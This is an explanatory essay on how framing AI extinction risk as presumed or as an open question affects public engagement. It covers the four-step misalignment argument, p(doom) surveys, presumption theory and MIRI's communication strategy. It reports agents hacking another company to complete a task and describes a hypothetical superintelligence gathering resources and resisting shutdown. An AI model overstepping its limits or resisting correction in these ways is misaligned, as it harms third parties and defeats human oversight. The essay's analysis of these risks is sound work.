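# Presuming AI extinction or leaving it an open question: how each framing affects public engagement with alignment

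## The extinction claim and how it reached the public

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some people who work on it believe that failure could kill everyone, and since 2023 they have said so in magazines, in open letters, to the US Senate and in a book with that claim as its title. Other people who are just as keen for the public to take alignment seriously think this is the wrong place to start. Some say nobody knows whether AI will lead to extinction, so an honest speaker should put it as a question. Others would rather begin with lost jobs, harm to children or misinformation, because most people already worry about those.

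### From misaligned goals to extinction

Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms people at practically every mental task, including designing better AI. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct such a system or switch it off. Alignment gets harder as systems improve. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes alignment as the question of whether a system will keep to human intentions and values as its capabilities grow, perhaps to the point where its makers cannot understand what it does.

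Developers build a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside it, over many rounds, until its output scores well, rather than by writing a list of rules. The result often works impressively, but no engineer can read the model's goals from those numbers, and it may reach a target in a way that nobody wanted. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites this as a small example of what worries researchers.

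The argument for extinction applies the same thought to far more capable systems. It has four steps:

1. Developers can build superintelligence, and they will if nothing stops them. Human ability is not a ceiling for machines.
2. Present methods will not reliably give a superintelligence the goals its makers want. The goals that developers specify in training may stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself.
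3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, materials and computing power, and harder to reach after a shutdown. A system with the wrong goals therefore has reason to gather resources and to keep people from interfering, whatever those goals happen to be.
4. In a contest with something much more capable than themselves, people would lose.

So a machine would not need to hate humans to cause their extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects two short versions of this argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that a superintelligence might have other uses for the resources in human bodies and the many more that humans need to survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something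 else". In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create today's AI, lists manipulation through talk, engineered viruses and cyberattacks as ways AI could wipe out humans. He adds that there are countless others.

A doubter can reject any step of the argument. The second is often disputed, because current AI learns from enormous amounts of human writing and might therefore understand human aims better than earlier designs would have. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, raised this point with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, at a public event later described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). It is a separate question whether understanding what people want is enough to make a system act on it, and people who accept the argument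 generally say it isn't.

Because the steps form a chain, modest disagreements about each one become large disagreements about the outcome. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 66%. At 60% each the result is about 13%, and at 30% each it is below 1%. This calculation is only an illustration, since it leaves out every other route to disaster. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors, whom *The three main doctrines* also quotes, describe one in which the economy, the state and other institutions each drift away from human influence, and the interaction of these changes leads to a loss of control without any machine seizing power.

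### How far the estimates spread

People in the field sum up all of this in one number, p(doom), short for "probability of doom". It is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will lead to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The name began as a joke of sorts, but in late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom), according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update.

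Estimates of the risk are hard to compare because they differ in time span, outcome and conditions. *The three main doctrines* lists Hinton's p(doom) as 50%, yet in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate". The second figure covered only the next ten years and only the death of all humans, and he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade. He was speaking for himself rather than Anthropic, as Financial Express points out, and he called the risk from today's models low. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) include two higher estimates alongside his. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said roughly 50% and gave no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three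 years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes.

People who publicly give a number for the risk of extinction are hardly a fair sample. Irving spoke in a series of filmed interviews whose makers concede this, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series. They approached people through their own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to accept.

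Surveys are better evidence, though they have problems too. AI Impacts, a research group, polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Those who were asked about extinction each got one of three versions of the question. In the plainest version, they estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates. A second version, with a 100-year limit, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. The third was specifically about humans failing to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the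 chance above 10%.

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the plain question had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. With the three versions pooled, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that at least a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

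That may be too strong, but if 26% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 25% or more, then at most about a quarter of them can think it more likely than not, though many researchers take the danger seriously. Even the answers of those who expect catastrophe cover permanent disempowerment as well as death.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. AI Impacts suspects that the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where it found the names. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects to the questions themselves. He declined to take part in the 2023 round because, as he said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, many of them come from an "AI-doomer" point of view, and asking them that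 way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies to critics in general that misunderstandings of the method have led people to underrate how robust it is.

Research that lets people answer in their own words gives Dietterich some support. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mentioned in Portfolio, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a researcher who spent a summer coding thousands of open answers reports worries that were more varied and more immediate than talk of extinction would suggest. These findings are compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked about it and still name something else first when nobody mentions it. More of the AI Impacts respondents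 themselves thought AI-assisted false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern (83%) than thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals (46%). Their extinction estimates also didn't lead them to agree on policy. When asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would leave them most optimistic, 34% chose faster and 34% chose slower.

Yudkowsky and Soares fall well outside this range. They are best known for claiming, without giving a percentage, that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. In its 2024 update, MIRI said that it expects loss of control to lead to extinction and considers it very unlikely that alignment research will advance quickly enough to prevent this.

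The condition explains some of the difference between them and the surveyed researchers, though nobody knows how much. A respondent who says 10% may be allowing for the chance that superintelligence never arrives, or that governments step in. When Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience the AI Impacts question, they told people to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and they acknowledge that this phrase may have raised the answers.

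### Public statements, 2023 to 2025

Until 2023, MIRI aimed its outreach mostly at technical people. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave the subject a much larger audience, and a series of public statements followed, each treating extinction a little differently.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI labs to pause such experiments for six months. The letter warns of "profound risks to society and humanity" and then mostly asks questions, such as whether people should let machines flood their information channels with untruth, automate all the jobs, or develop minds that might eventually replace them. Its questions about replacement and loss of control imply that extinction is possible but leave it open.

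Yudkowsky thought a pause was far too little. In *TIME* that same month, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and asserted that, without one, extinction was the outcome to expect. According to MIRI, the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's staff were surprised by how reasonably non-specialists responded.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published the shortest and most quoted of the texts in May. It is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Turing Award winners Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence calls extinction a risk but gives no probability, which is presumably why people with very different estimates could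 sign it.

The statement's brevity also drew the first well-founded complaint about its framing. In Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, a professor of AI who knew and respected many of the signatories did not object to reducing the risk, but wrote that they had offered no tangible scenario for how extinction might come about. He wrote that this left the public with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it. He added that those who make the claim have a duty to explain how it could happen.

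MIRI drew the opposite lesson from the public reaction in 2023, which persuaded its leaders that governments might still agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. They had lost most of their hope in technical research, and they began to prioritize policy and communications over it. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The book states outright that superhuman AI will cause human extinction if anyone builds it. It received prominent endorsements and some hostile reviews. Insider.gr, in its Greek version of a Bloomberg article, places the book at the most extreme end of warnings about AI.

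A month later the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement lists extinction last among its concerns, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security, and calls it only "potential". The Institute's most sweeping demand up to then therefore rested on a much weaker claim than the book's, and a reader who thinks extinction improbable could still sign.

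### What the dispute is about

By the end of 2025, the public had heard AI extinction presented as a question, a risk and a forecast. The events of 2026 brought it to many more people's attention, and the argument over which version to lead with intensified.

Success here could mean uptake or discussion quality. Uptake is whether people notice a message, change their beliefs, support a policy or act. Discussion quality is how far an exchange gives reasons, answers objections and leaves the participants better informed. MIRI believed that both had improved during 2023, but it offered this as an impression and was not a neutral observer. Either can also improve without the other. For example, a lecture succeeds at uptake if someone leaves frightened, certain and ready to sign a petition, even if they could not say which of the four steps a critic would attack.

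## What it means to presume extinction, and what it means to leave it open

A speaker who "presumes" that AI will kill everyone might be giving a high probability, expecting doubters to make the case against it, or talking as though no sensible person disagreed. People who object to one of these often end up arguing about another. In the comments on Soares's 2025 post *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader eventually told Soares and a critic that they were arguing about different things.

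### Presumption and the burden of proof

Argumentation theory is the study of how people give reasons and demand them from each other. Its accounts of presumption usually begin with Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop. A claim has the presumption when it is already in place and stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. The burden of proof lies with whoever disputes the claim, who has to give reasons and back down if they turn out to be too weak. *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) reports that Whately insisted a presumption is not "a preponderance of probability". Courts, for example, presume that an accused person is innocent without first estimating how many defendants are guilty.

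So a message can presume extinction without stating any probability, and a speaker can say 90% without presuming anything.

Godden and Walton treat presumption as a claim's status at a particular point in a discussion. Godden later wrote that the word "presumably" marks this status in ordinary speech, meaning that nobody has established the claim but anyone who rejects it has to say why. Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, says that much the same view is the standard account.

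Defeating a presumption takes less than proving the opposite. Godden and Walton compare it to a legal duty to produce some evidence, which is lighter than the duty to win the case. Someone can therefore defeat the presumption that superintelligence would kill everyone without proving that it would be safe. They need only a decent reason to doubt it, for example that training on human writing gives AI human aims. Both sides would then have to support their views, and the case for extinction might still turn out to be stronger.

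A presumption also needs grounds. The usual form is a general rule plus a fact that brings the case under it. For extinction it might run like this:

- Rule: presume that a machine far more capable than people is lethal if its makers cannot check its goals.
- Fact: nobody could check the goals of a superintelligence built with present methods.
- Presumption: such a superintelligence would be lethal.

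According to Godden and Walton, a person who invokes a presumption has to defend the fact it rests on, and also the rule if anyone challenges it. Until then, the burden of proof stays with that person. So a speaker can't avoid arguing for extinction by calling it the default. If the listener doesn't recognise that default, the conversation can't proceed until the speaker explains where it comes from.

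Whately's examples of presumptions do not clearly favor the extinction claim. He recognized a presumption against anything contrary to prevailing opinion, and another against restrictions, because he thought every restriction was in itself an evil. An AI company could cite both against a moratorium. Its opponents could cite his presumption against every change, since superintelligence would be a major change.

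They could also appeal to authority. Whately gave a presumption to the most eminent people in a field, and Soares similarly recommends asking dismissive listeners what they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers don't. That works reasonably well for the claim that AI poses a serious risk, but not for the claim that extinction is the expected outcome, since AI Impacts' surveys of researchers found medians of 5% and 10%. Whately also thought that experts' bias towards whatever raises their own standing often offset the presumption in their favour, and sometimes outweighed it.

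Alfred Sidgwick, a later critic whom Godden and Walton discuss, doubted that any of this applies outside institutions. A judge can enforce a burden of proof, but nobody can in everyday argument, where the only penalty for misplacing the burden is failing to convince the audience. Most public talk about AI is of that kind, because a listener who hears "prove me wrong" can stop listening. Legislation, however, can enforce a burden. The ban that the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* demands would place it on developers by law, because the ban would last until they had persuaded scientists and the public.

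Theorists disagree about how useful the concept of presumption is. *Argumentation Theory Without Presumptions* argues that other concepts already serve its purpose. *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?* makes a narrower objection that matters more here, criticising Walton for treating proposals as if they were propositions. "Superintelligence would kill everyone" is a proposition, so it is either true or false, whereas "Stop building it" is a proposal, and there can be good reasons both for and against it. Presuming that the prediction is true therefore doesn't settle what to do.

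### Framing

Framing is a broader idea. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as picking out some aspects of a subject and making them more prominent, so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. A warning about superintelligence can do all four: everyone might die, companies are racing to build something they don't understand, this is reckless, and they should stop. A warning about deepfakes from the same companies would promote different views. What a frame leaves out also matters, because people can hardly weigh a possibility they never hear about.

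Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described a program as certain to save 200, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble. When they described an identical program as one under which 400 would die, 22% chose it.

Those two descriptions state the same facts, but most framing choices in the AI dispute change the claim being made. Someone who says 90% and someone who says 10% disagree about the world, and an honest speaker can't swap one number for the other because audiences prefer it. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, argue that audiences often have good reason to respond differently to different frames, because the messages carry different information. They also regard framing as unavoidable, since a speaker has to put a message in some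 form. Even saying "nobody knows" whether AI will cause extinction draws attention to the uncertainty and away from, say, the size of the loss.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Here vᵢ is how good or bad a person thinks something is in one respect, and wᵢ is how much that respect counts for them. Suppose someone gives AI +2 for medical benefits and −4 for the risk of extinction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total is +0.8. If a week of news about extinction moves the weights to 0.5 each, the total falls to −1. This person has turned against AI even though they think extinction is no more likely than before. An argument that extinction is more likely than they thought would instead change the −4.

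### Four choices in one message

Anyone who plans to talk to the public about AI extinction has at least four things to decide:

- the topic that opens the message, such as extinction, lost jobs or bioweapons
- the credence it states, meaning how probable the speaker says extinction is, if the speaker says so at all
- who carries the burden of proof
- whether the speaker talks as if the claim were obvious

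Presumption framing, in the strict sense, means treating extinction as the default outcome and putting the burden of proof on doubters. Open-question framing means presenting extinction as possible but unsettled and inviting the audience to weigh it. A speaker who chooses either framing still has the other decisions to make.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 90% could follow Soares's suggestion for talking to a politician: say "you don't have to agree with me, Mr. Senator", state their best understanding of the evidence, and offer to go through the reasons whenever the senator likes. Meanwhile, the two can work together where their interests overlap. The senator hears a very alarming belief in plain language, but the speaker remains responsible for defending it.

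Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still be firm about what to do. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing this year will close it, and will expect anyone who wants it open to show that it is safe. One commenter on Soares's post doesn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but similarly suggests that a speaker can treat it as obvious and sensible that the threat is real and that society should do more about it.

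A fairly high probability estimate doesn't determine a policy either. Another commenter, reasoning from an estimate of 25%, was unwilling to say simply that AI development "should stop", because some ways of stopping it might leave the world much worse off. The commenter compared this to the position of Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah's regime to end, arguing that they were right in a sense but wrong to call for its end confidently, because so much depended on how it ended.

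The topic a speaker opens with is also separate from whether they presume extinction. A shared-concerns opening, which begins with worries the audience already has, can still lead into a speech that presumes it. For example, a speaker could open with office jobs, explain that AI is getting better at everything, and finish by announcing that it will kill us all. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also leaves extinction until last, but it keeps the question open by calling extinction only "potential". A speaker can equally well open with extinction and spend the next hour asking whether it will happen.

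Soares writes that people take the danger more seriously from someone who treats it as obvious and serious than from someone who seems ashamed of the belief. A critic he calls Buck agrees about the effect of seeming ashamed but thinks it is generally a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and they lose the chance to say that it isn't obvious to them. Buck tries to signal which of his claims are easier to accept, such as that AI is a huge deal, and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take people's stuff. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. The claim he mostly had in mind as obvious was that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they are doing.

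In practice, the four choices tend to be correlated. Speakers who put the chance of extinction at 90% probably sound surer than those who put it at 10%. Audiences also infer one choice from another. Someone who hears a speaker talk only about bioweapons will reasonably conclude that bioweapons are the speaker's main worry. This makes experiments hard to interpret. If researchers compare "AI will kill us" with "could AI kill us?", they change the credence, the burden and the manner at once, so the result can't show which of them affected the audience.

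### Precaution and presupposition

Under the precautionary argument, even a small chance of a vast loss can justify action. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. A very expensive safeguard can therefore be worth paying for, even with a 99% chance that nobody would have needed it. The argument puts the burden of proof on people who oppose the safeguard, but it doesn't depend on presuming that extinction will happen, so it can be used in an open-question message.

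Soares thinks that people who believe the danger is substantial do damage when they retreat to this argument. A commenter on his post, quoting Jeremy Gillen, suggests that it may also be unpersuasive because people regularly hear that they should worry about some tiny chance of a disaster, and they develop rules of thumb for ignoring such claims. The commenter connects this with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return, and has often seen Substack readers accuse AI safety advocates of this kind of trick. These are impressions from comment sections, so they don't show how common the reaction is.

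Soares adds that hardly anyone who has studied the issue thinks the chance of danger is small. Other commenters objected that they could name people who put it at around 1%, and at least a quarter of the answers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were no higher. Perhaps few of those researchers have studied the arguments closely. But for anyone who does think the chance is small, the small-chance argument is the honest one.

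Presupposition, which is easy to confuse with presumption, is what speakers take for granted in the wording of a sentence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), a speaker who says "It's the knave that stole the tarts" takes for granted that somebody stole them. So does a speaker who denies that it was the knave or asks whether it was. An ordinary implication disappears when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question, but a presupposition usually survives.

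The same test applies to the sentence published by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Someone who says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority still takes for granted that there is such a risk, and so does someone who asks whether it should be. Likewise, a politician who calls "preventing AI extinction" a waste of money has half conceded, by using the phrase, that there is something to prevent. A listener can cancel the assumption by saying outright that no such risk exists. Otherwise, listeners may quietly adjust their own assumptions to fit what the speaker takes for granted, which linguists call accommodation.

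Listeners can dispute a presumption that a speaker declares openly, but they may accept a presupposition without noticing it. A presupposition may also be much weaker than it sounds. For example, "the risk of extinction" assumes only that the risk is above zero. The subtitle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, contains a stronger presupposition. A reviewer who complains that the book never explains why superhuman AI would kill us all has, grammatically at least, granted that it would.

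### Eight sentences

The table below applies the four choices to the title of that book, the main part of the CAIS sentence, and six examples from Soares's comments under his post, three he approves of and three he rejects. Some entries are judgement calls, particularly those on the burden of proof, which a single sentence seldom makes explicit.

| Sentence | Does Soares approve? | Opening topic | Credence conveyed | Who has to argue | Spoken as obvious? |
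|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | His own title | Extinction | Near 100%, if someone builds it | The doubter | Yes |
| "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Not discussed | Extinction | Above zero, no figure | Anyone who denies that the risk exists | Only that a risk exists |
| "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky", and I think people ought to stop | Yes | The race to superintelligence | High, no figure | The speaker | Yes |
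| The danger is far from small: "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" | Yes | The listener's death | Higher than for any other cause of death | The speaker | No |
| "I think nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence", but I'm building it anyway | Yes | The race to superintelligence | None stated | The speaker | No |
| "Well we can all agree that it'd be bad" if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons | No | Bioweapons | None for extinction | Anyone who disagrees | Yes |
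| "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small", the stakes justify attention | No | A small chance of disaster | Low, for the sake of argument | Anyone against acting | No |
| "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk", and they should manage that | No | A threat to civilization | Low | Unclear | No |

None of the three sentences Soares approves of treats extinction as certain or puts the burden of proof on the listener. Another reader of the post noticed that all three are about what "I" think, which leaves the other person free to disagree, whereas "we can all agree" assumes their agreement. By that measure, the cautious sentence about bioweapons presumes more than the one about the listener's most likely cause of death. Soares is therefore arguing for candour rather than for presumption framing, even though his book's title is the clearest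 example of that framing in the table.

The cause-of-death sentence also requires less confidence than it first seems to. AI only has to be more likely than any other single cause, so a speaker could say it truthfully while giving AI well under a 50% chance of being the cause.

Soares objects to the rejected sentences because they don't match what the speaker believes. His objection to each assumes that the speaker privately thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing or substantial. The bioweapons sentence would be fine from a biosecurity specialist who worries mainly about bioweapons, and the one about unlikely cases would be fine from someone who puts the risk at 1%. The four choices describe a message, but readers also need to know what the speaker thinks to tell whether it is candid.

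### Hard cases

Some messages invite discussion of a subject but treat part of it as settled. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as helping people voice concerns and opening up discussion. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement of the same text, adds the hope of bringing extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without being dismissed. Yet the statement itself is a single sentence with no argument. It invites discussion about what to do, but relies on readers deferring to its signatories on whether there is a danger, which is Whately's presumption from authority.

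The wording also became stronger almost at once. The statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, without comparing the size of the risks. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone who signed the statement because even a 1% chance of extinction deserves attention might not have agreed with the headline.

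Asking a question does not necessarily leave the issue open. "How do we stop AI from killing everyone?" presupposes that AI threatens to kill everyone. The Future of Life Institute plainly expected readers to answer no to the questions in its 2023 letter.

A speaker may also be unsure of one claim and sure of a related one. Soares describes people who are unsure whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90%. When an official asks them about AI, they hesitate so much that they never mention their confident view that the present race is reckless. If they did, they would be leaving extinction open while presuming recklessness. Buck doubted that this confusion explains much of the hesitation, and neither of them had evidence beyond personal experience.

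The hardest warnings to classify are those that treat extinction as certain if some condition is met. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, the overall chance of extinction, or p(doom), is the chance that someone builds superintelligence multiplied by the chance that everyone dies if they do. One person could put these chances at 20% and 95%, and another at 95% and 20%, and both would have a p(doom) of 19%. Yet the first believes that building superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal and that people will probably hold back, while the second expects it to be built and probably go well.

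*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fits only someone who expects people not to build it. That person's truthful answer to "Will AI kill everyone?" would be "probably not". Soares has such people in mind when he writes that anyone whose hopes rest on humanity changing course should still say plainly that it is now heading for disaster. The title presumes that building the AI would kill everyone, but leaves open whether anyone will build it. Anyone who doubts the presumption has to dispute it by argument, because the only direct test would be to build the AI.

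The title is also broader than the claim behind it, which is about superhuman AI built with present methods. A critic who expects better methods before superhuman AI is built can reject the title and still accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about present methods.

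## The case for saying plainly that extinction is expected

MIRI tells politicians that they need to shut down development of the most capable AI systems worldwide, because nothing less will prevent extinction. Several well-meaning people have advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window, and preserve MIRI's credibility rather than risk it by being weird. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why it would ignore this advice. A year later, Soares argued that other people who fear extinction should speak just as plainly.

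### MIRI's reasons

MIRI expects legislators to trade concessions until any bill meant to keep humanity alive is too weak to do so. It thinks they will pass and enforce strong enough laws only once they understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, "including their children". Its main audience is therefore policymakers and their staff, but it also wants to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the voters elected officials have to please. In the meantime, it makes the smaller request that governments and AI labs set up an "off-switch", meaning the controls and agreements they would need to halt dangerous development later.

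MIRI gives three reasons for being blunt:

- Many other organizations already bargain, build coalitions and soften what they say. Many of their employees agree with MIRI in private, which leaves a gap for someone to say the same thing in public.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them.
- The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full message will motivate anyone to take them.

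Other groups' reticence justifies MIRI's bluntness, but it doesn't justify every group being blunt. If they all became blunt too, a legislator whom MIRI had alarmed might find nobody to negotiate a first bill with. An outsider also can't easily check what people at other organizations say in private.

MIRI offers no evidence that audiences can tell candour from manipulation, and one of its employees worries that they sometimes can't. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, Mitch, who joined the communications team in 2024, fears that when MIRI writes in an approachable and engaging way, readers will suspect it of trying to charm them or sell them something, and will look for hidden motives that aren't there. If he is right, people's suspicion of marketing extends to honest writing, and bluntness won't necessarily overcome it.

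Mitch also lists the team's rules. Its members speak bluntly, even when it makes them look less respectable. They label guesses as guesses, express their uncertainty, and try to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants. They don't inflate their demands as a bargaining tactic, and they ask for a halt that might last decades because they think nothing smaller would work. Some readers replied that MIRI's stated certainty makes it less credible.

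MIRI considers the need for drastic measures probably its most important reason, and here a great deal depends on what someone thinks of smaller measures. Suppose a mild bill has a 40% chance of passing and would lower the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, while a blunt campaign has a 2% chance of bringing about a shutdown that would lower it by 30 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works:

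- mild bill: 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 points
- blunt campaign: 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points

The blunt campaign has the larger expected benefit even though it fails 98% of the time. If the mild bill lowered the risk by 2 points, its expected reduction would be larger, at 0.8 points against 0.6. So MIRI, which expects partial measures to achieve almost nothing, can reasonably choose bluntness without showing that it usually works. Someone who thinks reporting rules or safety tests would help quite a bit needs better evidence before giving them up. The calculation also leaves out any effect of one bill on the next. A mild law might make a strong one easier to pass, or it might make people feel that they had already dealt with the problem.

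MIRI accepts that speaking plainly about extinction may lead people to discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, and hopes that its reputation for straight talk will outlast these setbacks. It has trouble measuring whether its op-eds, podcasts and interviews have any effect, and thinks it is very likely making some mistakes.

### Soares's argument

MIRI's strategy leaves diplomatic groups to carry on being diplomatic. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares tells their members that they are making a mistake, particularly those who work on policy in Washington. When a critic asked what exactly he was claiming, he replied with a list, which comes to roughly this:

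1. People whose real worry is superintelligence often talk about something else, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, perhaps because they expect it to be more palatable.
2. Often it isn't more palatable.
3. Talking about it uses up time, confuses listeners, arouses their suspicion, and can turn possible allies into opponents.
4. Many speakers don't notice any of this, because they confuse feeling uncomfortable about a message with evidence that it would go over badly.

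The critic was Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and also disputed Soares's advice about treating claims as obvious. Shlegeris thought the post didn't make clear which of these claims it was defending. The strongest claim he found in it was that people in politics should always describe an issue exactly as it looks to them, whatever the audience. He called that claim obviously false but said it might be good advice for Soares and many of the people they both know.

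Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a message, and he says in a footnote that it has nothing to do with being impolite. He accepts that people who come across as arrogant or overconfident annoy their listeners and can cause a backlash. One commenter wanted him to go much further and call the people who build advanced AI evil, arguing that nobody will believe their children are in danger if the speaker won't denounce those responsible. Another replied that this closes off communication and makes it harder for people at AI companies to change their minds gradually. Soares's argument doesn't depend on which commenter is right, because a speaker can say that a company is likely to kill everyone and still be civil to its employees.

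### Do people hide the real worry?

Soares's best-known example comes from a dinner in late 2024 with an unnamed elected official. He encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought, and the boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries. They feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems, and superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", and they thought it could start within three years.

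The other guests told Soares afterwards that they were surprised. He reports that they have spoken more candidly at later meetings he attended, and that this seemed to him to have good effects.

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI kills almost everyone, yet a commenter noticed the same habit in its authors, who often say in interviews and discussions that AI might "end up taking over". The two examples show that people do substitute milder language, but not how common this is.

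Soares has heard the objection that many people in Washington really do worry about bioweapons. He responds by asking whether they would still want to deal with bioweapons first if the whole world already believed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bets that they wouldn't, and that they chose the subject because they think others will be receptive to it. But a person who fails this test isn't necessarily embarrassed by their larger fear. They might have sensibly chosen bioweapons because they saw a realistic chance of getting something done.

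### Is the milder subject easier to accept?

The official whom guests misjudged at the dinner already feared extinction, so the story can't show whether plain speech convinces officials who don't. People have also suggested to Soares that politicians at such dinners say what they think their supporters want to hear. He admits that the evidence is harder to pass on because he can't share all the details.

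He puts more weight on the endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As far as he recalls, he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. He had expected a much weaker response. Almost everyone the two reached through a distant acquaintance thought the subject was at least important, and most endorsed the book. This group included the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry.

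Soares describes how other approaches went. Most famous people who received cold emails, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, didn't reply. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had endorsed it publicly when he wrote the post. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of everyone they asked, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so nobody can work out the overall success rate.

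Five out of seven is 71%, but with so few people the figure is very uncertain. Even if Soares had picked the seven at random from all national security professionals, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 96%. He didn't pick them at random, and a person who agrees to read a book about extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who declines. An endorsement also doesn't mean that the endorser expects extinction, since people often recommend books whose conclusions they only partly accept.

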